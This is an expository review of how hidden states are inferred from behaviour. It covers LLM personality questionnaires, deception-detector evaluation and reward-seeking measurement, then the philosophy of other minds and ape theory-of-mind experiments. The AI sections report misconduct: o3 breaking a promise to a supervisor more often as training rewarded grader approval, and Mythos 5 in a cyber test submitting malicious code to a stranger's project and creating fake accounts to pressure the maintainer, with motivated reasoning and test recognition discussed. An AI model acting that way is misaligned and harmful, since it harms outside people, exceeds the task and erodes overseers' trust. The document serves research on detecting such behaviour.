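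Answers can also become unstable when researchers change something that should not matter. Tosato and colleagues gave models the same questions in 250 different orders. Even for models with more than 400 billion parameters, the standard deviation of answers to the same question was typically more than 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Rewriting items to suit language models, for example by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", left the answers about as unstable.

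### Comparing models' answers with their behaviour

A questionnaire could be reliable, balanced and suited to language models, and still fail to predict what they do. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested for this problem with 300 new items about the habits of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. About half of the direct-rating items were reversed. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five factors with alpha values of at least 0.93, partly because Contreras selected the 100 items that best fitted the factors.

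Contreras then collected 2,500 responses from the same models to ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of these responses, and three language models rated all of them. The table shows how far the different measures agreed about which models had more of each characteristic:

| | Self-report and human ratings | Human and language-model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
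| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Noise in the human ratings does not fully explain their low correlations with self-report. The human ratings were consistent enough that a perfect questionnaire could have reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings, yet the models' descriptions of their own caution did not match those ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

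Verbosity is a partial exception, but with only 25 models its correlation could still be zero (95 per cent interval −0.18 to 0.70). Models that described themselves as verbose also did not reliably write more words. The average correlation of 0.09 is more precise, and its upper limit of 0.18 rules out a moderate average relationship.

Language models may be poor judges of whether another model's self-description is accurate. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely statistically significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. If the difference is real, a researcher who checked self-reports only against language models' ratings would wrongly think the ratings confirmed them.

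Tests designed for people have shown similar gaps when given to language models. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality, and found that the scores did not match behaviour in realistic tasks and sometimes correlated negatively with it. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how 22 models described their own characters. The proprietary models' descriptions were coherent and human-like, but the study also found that models did not behave as they described themselves. For example, models that claimed to be precise still invented facts. People also have limited insight into their own minds, but their answers on the personality inventory varied mainly with the trait being measured.

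### Whether models have stable dispositions

These results mean that ordinary questionnaire scores, as they stand, cannot be treated as measures of traits that distinguish one model from another. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models lack stable dispositions, which the results do not show. An item such as "I like to go to parties" may measure nothing in a system that cannot attend one, even if the system has other consistent habits.

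Contreras's ratings are evidence that such habits exist. People and language models rated the responses separately and broadly agreed about which models were more cautious or more original. That agreement would be hard to explain unless the models differed consistently in their behaviour, at least on the 20 requests in the study. Developers who want to know how cautious a model is should therefore look at samples of its behaviour before its description of itself.

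In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models situations with two defensible courses of action and recorded how often each model chose the option associated with a particular cultural value. Changing the topic, the model's assigned role, the language or the randomness of its answers could shift scores by more than 20 per cent of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. The scores therefore cannot describe a model's values independently of the test conditions, although the ranking may reflect real differences.

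A stable ranking can also come from response bias. As Didenko and colleagues point out, if the option that counts towards the score always appears in the same place, a model's preference for that place adds a constant amount to its score. Asking each question twice, with the options swapped the second time, cancels out the effect.

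## Testing the method where the hidden state is known

Swapping the options removes one known bias from a model's score, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the score reflects the model's values. To learn how often an inference from behaviour is right, researchers need a *known-state test*, in which somebody has set the hidden state or recorded it independently.

Many studies, including those of Baker and colleagues, check only whether observers agree, and observers can share a mistake. In the hundred days of email described earlier, the colleague wrote 28 curt emails, 12 of them on tired days. Suppose ten co-workers all take a curt email to mean that the colleague is tired, and any other email to mean that the colleague is not. They agree every time and are right on 76 days. Someone who ignored the emails and always answered "not tired" would be right on 80.

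A sleep diary would reveal the problem, but only if the colleague filled it in without consulting the emails. The test days should also resemble the days on which people will use the method. If half of the test days were tired days, 75 per cent of curt emails would come from tired days, compared with 43 per cent in the original hundred. The test also needs days that weren't used to develop the method. A co-worker who tried fifty possible signs of tiredness and kept the one that best fitted last month's diary would need another month's diary to test it.

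### Inferring the values and motives of assigned characters

Researchers can tell a language model which values to act out and then watch what it does, whereas they can't assign values to a person. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) had the small model Llama 3.1-8B play 36 characters in a text-based dungeon game. Each character had one of nine value profiles from the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, which combine an attitude to rules (lawful, neutral or chaotic) with a moral stance (good, neutral or evil). Each also had one of four motivations: wealth, safety, exploration or speed.

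The agent moved through a grid of 100 rooms towards an exit. In the final version, 81 per cent of the rooms contained a moral dilemma, such as an officer offering power in return for help with corruption. The agent could engage with the dilemma, disrupt it or ignore it. Another 15 per cent contained an object to take or leave, such as a heavy golden idol, which suits a character who wants wealth but not one who wants speed.

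After filtering, Starace and Soule had 10,338 episodes, each a single attempt at the game. They trained neural networks on 7,232 of them, used 1,547 to choose between versions, and kept 1,559 for the final test. One network guessed the motivation and another guessed the value profile:

| | Motivation | Value profile |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 4 | 9 |
| Accuracy expected by chance | 25% | 11% |
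| Accuracy achieved | 98–100% | 34% |
| Information available | 2.00 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Information recovered | 1.95 bits | 0.52 bits |

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such questions can pick out one of four equally common motivations, so learning a character's motivation gives 2 bits. Learning which of nine equally common value profiles a character has gives log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The information recovered is the average drop in uncertainty when someone learns the network's guess. For value profiles, the guess leaves an average of 2.65 bits of uncertainty, so it narrows nine possibilities to the equivalent of about six equally likely ones (2^2.65 ≈ 6.3).

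Accuracy varied a good deal between the nine profiles:

| | Good | Neutral | Evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | 36% | 23% | 42% |
| Neutral | 26% | 34% | 28% |
| Chaotic | 30% | 28% | 59% |

The network used "true neutral", the profile in the centre of the table, as a default. It gave this answer for 16 per cent of episodes, although only 11 per cent had that profile, and the answer was right 23 per cent of the time. Many of the mistakes involved characters who were good, or who were neutral on one scale.

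Starace and Soule explain the difference between motivations and values by how each affects behaviour. A motivation changes which objects the agent collects and how far it wanders, and these differences build up over an episode. Values often change the reason for an action without changing the action. A lawful good character may help a stranger out of duty, a neutral good one out of compassion and a true neutral one to keep things in balance. Helping therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between these profiles. Betraying the stranger fits fewer profiles, which may be why evil characters were easier to identify on average. But this explanation doesn't fit neutral evil characters, whom the network identified less often than lawful good ones.

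Weak evidence can add up over many decisions. An episode contained about 75 decisions on average, and if each independently favoured the true profile over a rival by only 1.1 to 1, together they would favour it by more than 1,000 to 1 (1.1⁷⁵ ≈ 1,270). Either most decisions carried less information than that about similar profiles, or the network failed to use it. Starace and Soule acknowledge that the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. An older type of network reached only 24 per cent, so a better one might still improve on 34 per cent.

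### What the labels in the experiment mean

The known label in this experiment is the instruction the researchers gave the model. They know they told it to play a chaotic evil character seeking wealth, but they did not verify that it had any corresponding internal state. The experiment therefore tests how well someone can identify a role from a performance, and the same model played every role.

To make sure that the instruction had some effect, the researchers kept only episodes in which the agent earned at least 70 per cent of the points available for actions that suited its character. This makes the labels more meaningful, but it also means that the networks were never given an agent that mostly acted out of character. The scoring is sometimes odd. In one example, a warden offers a chaotic evil agent power over helpless prisoners, and the agent reports the abuse to the authorities. The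 scoring scheme gave this action 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the profile. An observer who took it as a sign of goodness would have been marked wrong, although most people would probably make the same inference.

The instructions may also have made motivations easier to identify than values. In the instruction for speed, items that reduce turns "are what you want and must have", which nearly specifies the behaviour. For values, the agent got the name of a profile and a reference to the game's handbook. This difference in wording may explain some of the gap between 98 and 34 per cent, so the experiment is worth repeating with equally specific instructions for both.

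The nine profiles also overlap by design. The game's designers wrote them to help players imagine characters, and the researchers' scoring sometimes gave neighbouring profiles identical points for the same action. Low accuracy on such categories does not imply that all values are hard to infer. A test of whether an agent keeps promises, for example, might yield much higher accuracy.

### Using the trained networks on other models

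Starace and Soule next had three other language models play the same characters, and used the networks without retraining them:

| Model playing the characters | Value profile correct | Motivation correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (original) | 34% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 22% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 11% | 64% |

Accuracy on value profiles fell to chance for Llama 3.3-70B, where the network answered "lawful good" 99 per cent of the time. It was about twice chance for Mistral, although the paper describes it as falling to chance on all three models. Among the motivations, the network still identified wealth almost every time, but it identified safety only 6 to 21 per cent of the time.

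Poor acting doesn't seem to be the cause, because another language model, judging the performances without knowing which model produced them, rated Llama 3.3-70B among the best at staying in character. The networks' input included a question that the agent asked before each action. These questions averaged 14 words for the original model and 40 for Llama 3.3-70B, so the networks had probably learned some of the original model's writing style as well as how its characters behave. Nobody retrained the networks on the other models, so the results don't show how well they would do with that training.

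The 34 per cent figure therefore applies to one game, one set of profiles and one model. The ranking generalises somewhat better, because motivations were easier to identify than value profiles on every model. The ranking is also plausible, because a state that changes what an agent does should be easier to infer than one that changes only the agent's reasons. But a monitoring system with near-perfect accuracy on one model could be wrong 40 per cent of the time on the next, and its users would not notice unless they ran a new test with known states.

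### The labelling problem for deception

Starace and Soule could look up what they had told each agent to be. Labels are harder to get when testing a lie detector for AI systems, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They focus on *strategic deception*, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something. To label an output as strategic deception, a researcher must already have decided what the system believes and what it is trying to do, which are the hidden states the detector is supposed to help find.

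Researchers who study animals face a similar difficulty. A stick insect can't help fooling predators, because its body does it. An opossum plays dead only when it feels threatened, but the response is instinctive. A poker player bluffs because of what the other players will think. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play, may be trying to mislead its owner, or may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest checking whether the dog whines just as much when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, it has probably learned a habit.

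Researchers have trained a language model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model misleads Alice, but it may be responding to her name much as the opossum responds to a threat. Whether it has a strategy depends on what it would do in other situations, such as when Alice already knows the answer.

Role-play adds another complication. In one test from the MASK benchmark, the prompt tells the model that it is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied that there had been one, and described its own ramrod posture and unflinching gaze as a novelist might. The benchmark labels the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone, because it seems to have treated the prompt as a writing exercise.

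A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, it usually kept saying it was Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the same request made it identify itself as Gemini again. They take the first result to mean that the prompt had changed the model's belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie, and a detector would be right to treat it as honest.

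Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe belief, desire and action as a triad: knowing any two helps an observer infer the third. With animals, an observer can usually make a good guess at the desire, such as food or escape, and infer the belief from the action. With language models, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. If a model only holds conversations, the observer also has no separate actions to compare with its words.

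Agreement between labels can't replace a known hidden state here either. In another MASK scenario, a church's assistant admits that the staff know about rodents but invents reassuring details about where the rodents are. The benchmark counts the answer as honest because it checks only whether the model lied about what the staff know. A language model used as a judge read the whole conversation and labelled the answer a lie, and Smith and colleagues often sided with that judge. But if they used the judge's labels as the correct answers, the judge would score 100 per cent by definition.

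They consider several remedies and find each useful but incomplete. Researchers could look for statements that a model knows to be false, whatever its reason for making them, but they would still have to establish what it knows. They could take labels from the model's written reasoning, but this would miss any deception that the model does not write down. They could train a false belief into the model, but to check that the training had worked, they would again have to establish what the model believes.

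Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents that act in complex environments, where an agent's actions can contradict its words, and about research into how stable models' beliefs are across situations. They also propose a test that doesn't require labelling individual lies. Two equally skilled players play a game that rewards lying, and only one gets the lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector provides useful information. However, its success might be specific to that game. In Werewolf, for example, players with a secret role have most reason to lie, so a detector could succeed by recognising the role. Researchers would therefore need to try the detector in other games too.

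### Giving a model contrasting beliefs

The sceptical-owner test changes the situation, and researchers can similarly change a language model's beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether models try to do what users want or whatever the *grader* will reward. The grader is the automated process that scores their work during training. When it rewards what users want, both aims lead to the same behaviour, so observers cannot tell from that behaviour which aim a model has.

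The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, graders prefer one way of writing a list in computer code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured

gap = rate of style A when graders prefer A and users prefer B − rate of style A when graders prefer B and users prefer A

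A model that has a fixed preference for style A will use it equally often in both cases, so its gap is zero. A positive gap means that the model shifts towards the style the grader prefers.

Changing only one of a model's beliefs would not have been enough to identify its motive. If a model learns only that graders like style A and then uses it more, it may be trying to please graders, or it may be trying to please users and have concluded that they like the style too. In early trials, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must approve of the law, and adopted the style.

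Højmark and colleagues first ran a known-state test on three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please either graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for each version. On three other sets of tasks, it found that the version trained to please users slightly favoured graders. Højmark and colleagues attribute this result to the model rather than the method, because the original model already favoured graders and separate checks had shown that the training to please users was the least successful of the three. This explanation is plausible, but a known-state test is less convincing when researchers question the known state after an unexpected result. The version trained to please users did favour users more than the original model had, so the method seems more reliable for detecting changes in a model's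 preferences than for identifying whom it most wants to please.

They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish the job only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
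|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the gaps involving graders increased, while those between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little. If the later model were just more easily influenced by documents, its response to every authority should have grown. The pattern across authorities is therefore good evidence that training made the model more sensitive to what it believed graders wanted.

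The experiment cannot show why the model cares about graders. It might value their approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further changes to itself. Either motive would produce the same gap while a grader is present. The method also works only if the documents changed the model's beliefs as intended, and the models did not always recall what they had read. A small gap could therefore mean that the model doesn't care about graders, or that it did not recall the new belief during the task.

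### Replaying an incident with changed facts

Researchers sometimes want to explain something a model has already done. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

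During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people involved as "personas", which suggests that it innocently mistook them for simulated characters in the test. If that false belief caused the attack, correcting it should stop the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident. On long tasks, the model works from a running summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet's responses, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

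With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it lacked the relevant facts. An explicit prohibition also affected its behaviour far more than information about who would be harmed did. With only 25 samples, the true rate of attack despite the prohibition could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

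The replay does not show what the model believed during the attack. The model may have accepted the new facts but given them no weight, or it may have given one answer when asked and relied on a different assumption while working. Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation based on a form of *motivated reasoning*, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion allows it to continue with the task. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. But a human who uses such assistants would have the same file, so the researchers don't count it as evidence either way. They counted 15 kinds of such invalid arguments, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

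A strong expectation that everything in a test is staged could also produce one-sided arguments. Two further findings favour motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models, and it called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, although the evidence did not support this. Järviniemi and colleagues still call their evidence about the cause fairly indirect, because they know little about how Anthropic trained the model.

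They also ran the replay on other models and reported results for six of them. Five of the six also frequently attacked in conditions where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

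To find out whether the incident was unusual, they also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of samples, and Anthropic's later model Opus 5.5 never did. When Opus 5 held back, its written reasoning mainly said that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5 mainly mentioned practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. A model that holds back because of a practical obstacle might attack when the obstacle is gone.

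Opus 5.5's record is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic's newer models recognised that the scenario might be a test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of samples. The newer models may be better behaved, or better at noticing when they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues suggest that contrasting beliefs could help with such problems, because researchers would instil the beliefs through training, without putting clues in the task that a model could recognise as a test.

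## Judging whether there is a mind behind the behaviour

A sleep diary can show whether the colleague was tired, but it can't show that the colleague feels anything at all, because people can directly check only their own minds. An automaton that behaved exactly like the colleague but felt nothing would send the same curt emails, yawn just as often and write the same diary entries. Each of these traces is therefore equally likely whether the colleague has a mind or is such an automaton, which means its likelihood ratio is 1. In philosophy, the *problem of other minds* is the question of how anyone can justify believing in minds besides their own.

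The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* distinguishes a "thin" problem, how to know what another person thinks or feels, from a "thick" one, how to know that other people think or feel at all. Psychologists who estimate tiredness or extraversion are working on the thin problem and assume that other people do think and feel. Even telepathy would not solve the thick problem because, as the philosopher A. J. Ayer pointed out, someone who came to share another person's pain would simply have a pain of their own.

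### Mill's argument from analogy

In 1865 John Stuart Mill gave what became the traditional account of how we judge that other people have minds. Suppose Ruth burns her hand, feels pain and winces. She then sees Omar, who has a body like hers, burn his hand and wince, and infers that he felt pain too.

Critics object that Ruth can never check her conclusion. The objection is weak because scientists accept many hypotheses they cannot check directly. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* adds that being able to check the conclusion would not support it, since a check might refute it.

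The objection that Ruth generalises from a single case is harder to answer. She is like someone who opens one of eight billion boxes, finds a coin and decides that every box contains one. Her sample is also biased, because only someone with a mind can check for one, so she would find a mind even if hers were the only one.

Ayer replied that Ruth has seen pain and wincing go together on thousands of occasions. But she has seen this in only one body, which is like looking into the same box thousands of times. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson argued more convincingly in 1972 that one case can be enough to establish a causal link. For example, a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample expects other samples of the same compound to melt at the same temperature.

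Hyslop later argued that we should infer feelings from brain states. Similar effects can have different causes, since a smoke alarm may go off because of a fire or burnt toast, but similar causes have similar effects. If a certain kind of brain activity causes pain in Ruth, the same kind should cause pain in Omar.

This is the most convincing version of the argument, but it uses behaviour mainly as evidence about the brain. Omar's wince matters because it suggests that his brain is doing what Ruth's did. The argument works well for other people, whose brains are much like hers, but it is much less useful for an octopus or a computer until somebody knows which features of the brain matter.

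### Inference to the best explanation

Many philosophers now prefer to infer other minds the way physicists infer unseen electrons, as the best explanation of what they observe. Pain, for example, best explains why Omar winces, swears and runs his hand under the tap. Robert Pargetter, who defended this argument in 1984, considered rival explanations, such as God controlling other people like puppets, and found them implausible. The argument does not start from Ruth's own case, so it can extend to animals that behave quite differently from her.

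A more serious rival explanation of Omar's behaviour uses physical causes alone. Signals travel from his hand to his spinal cord and brain, other signals travel to his muscles, and he winces. If physiologists could trace every step, a feeling would seem to add nothing to the explanation, and a preference for simple theories would be a reason to leave it out.

One answer is that the pain may be one of those physical steps under another name, as the heat of a metal rod is the motion of its particles. *Functionalists* give a similar answer, defining pain by its role as the inner state that injuries typically cause and that typically leads to wincing and crying out. If Omar has a state with that role, he is in pain, and Ruth can infer this from his behaviour and circumstances. Hyslop objected that this assumes what Ruth wants to establish, because nobody can know that functionalism is true of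 minds in general without first knowing that other people have minds and that the theory fits them.

Andrew Melnyk argued in 1994 that Omar's behaviour alone can support Ruth's belief that some inner state makes him wince, but not her belief that the state hurts, because she knows what hurting is only from her own experience. He therefore combined the argument from behaviour with the argument from one's own experience, and this seems the best defence available. It does not prove that Omar has feelings, and no observation of his behaviour could. It relies on the prior judgement that if one person had feelings and billions of physically similar people had none, nothing would explain that very large difference.

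### Criteria and direct perception

Ludwig Wittgenstein rejected the comparison with physics. He distinguished *symptoms*, which we learn from experience to associate with something, from *criteria*, which are part of a word's meaning. On this view, someone who didn't know that itching makes people scratch would not fully understand the word "itch". Scratching is therefore a criterion of itching, although a person can itch without scratching.

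Norman Malcolm used Wittgenstein's work to attack Mill's starting assumption that each person learns what pain is from their own case. If "pain" named something that only one person could ever check, whatever seemed to that person the right use of the word would be right, so the word would have no standard of correct use. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor replied in 1965 that children can learn mental words by learning to explain what people do in terms of their thoughts and feelings. The words would then have a public meaning even if behaviour were only evidence of the mental states they name.

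Criteria also leave a gap between behaviour and mental state, because people can scratch without itching. Crispin Wright accepts that criteria justify a claim only until further evidence defeats it, such as evidence that the person is acting. John McDowell tries to close the gap by arguing that an observer sees something different when an expression is genuine than when it is fake, even if she cannot tell the two apart. When Omar is in pain and his face shows it, Ruth can see that he is in pain, even though he could have been pretending. This explains how Ruth could know that Omar is in pain, but it doesn't help her find out whether he is pretending.

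Fred Dretske claimed, more modestly, that Sally can see that Tom is angry without seeing his anger, just as people can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing its heat. This requires that Tom would not look angry to her unless he was. In statistical terms, the look must be highly specific to anger. The evidence on scowling suggests that a stranger's face often fails this condition, but someone who has lived with Tom for years may know a look that meets it. Dretske thought that Sally simply presupposes that Tom has a mind.

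These views differ on whether mental states lie hidden behind behaviour:

| View | Hidden state behind behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Argument from analogy | Yes, and people infer it by comparison with themselves |
| Best explanation | Yes, and people infer it as the cause of what they see |
| Dretske | Yes, but people can often see that it is present |
| Wittgensteinian criteria | No, behaviour is part of what mental words mean |
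| McDowell, Max Scheler, Maurice Merleau-Ponty | No, at least some states show openly in behaviour |
| Behaviourism | No, a mental state is a disposition to behave in certain ways |
| Eliminative materialism | No, mental states do not exist |

Dennett's intentional stance is closest to behaviourism here, since it ties having beliefs to being predictable.

Rejecting the assumption that mental states are hidden would change less in practice than it might seem. Someone who believes that anger can be visible in a face still has to decide whether a one-word email expresses anger, and Bayes' rule is just as useful for that decision.

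### Putnam's super-spartans

Hilary Putnam attacked behaviourism in *Brains and Behavior* (1963) by imagining a community of "super-spartans". The adults feel pain as intensely as anyone and dislike it as much, but they have trained themselves never to wince, groan or flinch. They still calmly report when something hurts. Putnam then imagined people who have also stopped reporting pain and deny knowing what it is. Scientists might still discover their pain by decoding their unspoken thoughts from their brain signals.

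If people can feel pain without ever showing it, pain is not the same thing as pain behaviour. A behaviourist can reply that these people are still disposed to wince, and would do so if they had no reason to hide their pain. But reasons and the wish to hide something are themselves mental states, so this reply does not explain pain in terms of behaviour alone.

A follower of Wittgenstein can object that the story makes sense only because other people do show pain. If no creature had ever winced or cried out, it is hard to see how anyone could have come to use the word "pain", or what would make a silent inner state a case of it. The objection is plausible, but it supports a link between pain and behaviour across a whole population, and an individual could still feel pain and show nothing. A surgical patient who receives a muscle relaxant and too little anaesthetic comes fairly close to this,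 because they may feel the operation without being able to move.

### Block's look-up machine

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could converse as well as a person for, say, an hour without being intelligent. In his example, programmers write down every sensible conversation of that length that the machine could have, choosing its lines as a particular person might. When the user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly what both sides have typed so far, and prints the next line. Block held that the machine would have no more intelligence than a toaster, and that the intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'.

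Block wanted to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies, not just on whether they are sensible. His example concerns thought rather than feeling, but if a list of stored sentences can imitate thought, it can presumably also imitate complaints about pain.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. If the user has only 1,000 possible messages at each turn, there are 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, sequences of messages after 20 turns, about ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. Block replied that the machine only has to be conceivable, because the question is what intelligence means. This is a fair answer to someone who defines intelligence by behaviour, but it doesn't address the view of the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, who treats conversation as evidence of intelligence. He argues that a machine that passes a long enough test in the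 real universe cannot be using a look-up table, because no table could be large enough.

Putnam's and Block's examples therefore show that neither mind nor behaviour guarantees the other, but not how often one occurs without the other. Block's machine also shows that behaviour can be good evidence of a mind outside the system that produces it. The machine's witty replies would be excellent evidence that a witty programmer had existed.

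### The logical problem in research on apes

Researchers who study chimpanzees rarely doubt that the animals have minds. The long dispute over whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind concerns the narrower question of whether they think of *others* as having minds. Many experiments test whether chimpanzees understand that others can see.

In one set of studies, a subordinate chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for food. The subordinate was more willing to approach the food if the dominant had not watched an experimenter hide it. The subordinate was also more willing to approach if one dominant, Joe, had watched but another, Mary, then replaced him. A natural conclusion is that the subordinate knew Mary had not seen the food.

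Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk reject this conclusion in *Chimpanzee minds*. The subordinate could have reasoned, "Joe was there and facing the food, so he will probably go for it. Mary was not there, so she probably won't." This reasoning mentions only where the others were and which way they faced. Other researchers named the difficulty the *logical problem*, and it has three steps:

1. An ape can't see another ape's seeing. To work out what the other sees, it must first notice something observable, such as the direction of its face.
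2. An ape that notices this can also learn what animals facing in that direction usually do.
3. The observable facts and the learned pattern are then enough to predict the behaviour, whether or not the ape also thinks about sight.

Further controls do not help, because removing the observable cue would also leave an ape that understands seeing with nothing to base its response on. Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, adds that appeals to simplicity favour the sceptic. An ape that thinks about sight also needs the behavioural categories, so the theory that apes understand seeing always requires more assumptions.

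### Goggles and barriers

To escape the problem, Povinelli and Vonk adapted a proposal by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee puts a red bucket over its head and sees nothing, then puts on a blue one and can see out. It then sees people wearing the buckets for the first time, one in red and one in blue. If it begs for food only from the person in the blue bucket, it must be using its own experience of the buckets, because it has never seen how people behave when wearing them.

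In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) ran two tests of this kind at a sanctuary in Uganda. In the first, 25 chimpanzees looked through a mask made of fly screen on one day and tried an opaque mask on another. An experimenter then held up a mask of the same colour and turned towards a toy. Whichever mask they had tried, the chimpanzees looked at that toy in about 60 per cent of trials and at a toy on the other side in about 33 per cent. Infants aged 18 months had passed a similar test with blindfolds.

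In the second test, eighteen chimpanzees competed with an experimenter for food. They could steal banana from either of two boxes while she watched from the other side, ready to pull the food away if she saw a hand. One box had an opaque lid and the other a lid of fly screen. Both lids looked opaque to the chimpanzees when closed, but they had earlier seen through the screen lid while it was open. They chose the opaque box about 56 per cent of the time, significantly more often than in a control condition in which the experimenter had left the room.

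That is a small effect, amounting to 13 or 14 choices of the better box in 24 trials, compared with the 12 expected by chance. The chimpanzees did no better when the second lid was plainly transparent, although that should have been easier. The control condition also compared the opaque lid with a transparent one, so the experiment did not test whether chimpanzees prefer an opaque lid to a screen when nobody is watching. Karg and colleagues did check whether the animals had learned the right choice through reward, and found no improvement over the trials.

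A later experiment used false beliefs. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, let 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans look at a white cloth barrier from close up. For about half of them it was opaque, and for the others it was possible to see through it. From a distance the two kinds looked identical. All the apes then watched the same video, in which a man saw a costumed character hide an object in one of two boxes. The man went behind the barrier, and the character moved the object to the other box and then took it away. When the man came back, he reached between the boxes for six seconds while an eye tracker recorded where the apes looked. The score was

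(time on first box − time on second box) / (total time on both)

An ape that thinks the man saw nothing should expect him to search the first box, and so get a positive score. The apes whose barrier had been opaque did look longer at the first box. Those who had not taken an earlier test of the same design averaged 0.52, which means they spent about three-quarters of their looking time on that box. The other group showed no significant preference, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.033).

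However, only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box, and there was no difference in which box they looked at first. If the barrier had no effect, two independent measures would produce at least one significant result about 10 per cent of the time. The risk here is probably lower, because the measures are related and Kano and colleagues had found the same pattern of looking times in an earlier study. Even so, the evidence for the effect is fairly weak.

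Even if the effect is real, sceptics can reply that the ape may learn only whether a certain barrier blocks a straight line between a face and an object in the first phase. It can then apply a rule such as "people search where they last had a clear line to the object", without any idea that the man has an experience of seeing. Gergely Csibra had already raised this objection in 1998, and both teams of experimenters discuss it. In *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, Andrews argues that the bucket experiment proposed by Povinelli and Vonk fails by their own standard, and suggests testing instead whether apes search for explanations when someone behaves strangely. Povinelli has since become much less hopeful that any such experiment can work.

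In a more recent attempt, Robert Lurz and colleagues found that chimpanzees begged more from a person whose back was turned when a mirror showed the person's face than when a photograph of the face replaced the mirror. Povinelli answers that a reflection is more lifelike than a photograph, and chimpanzees may simply beg more from lifelike faces.

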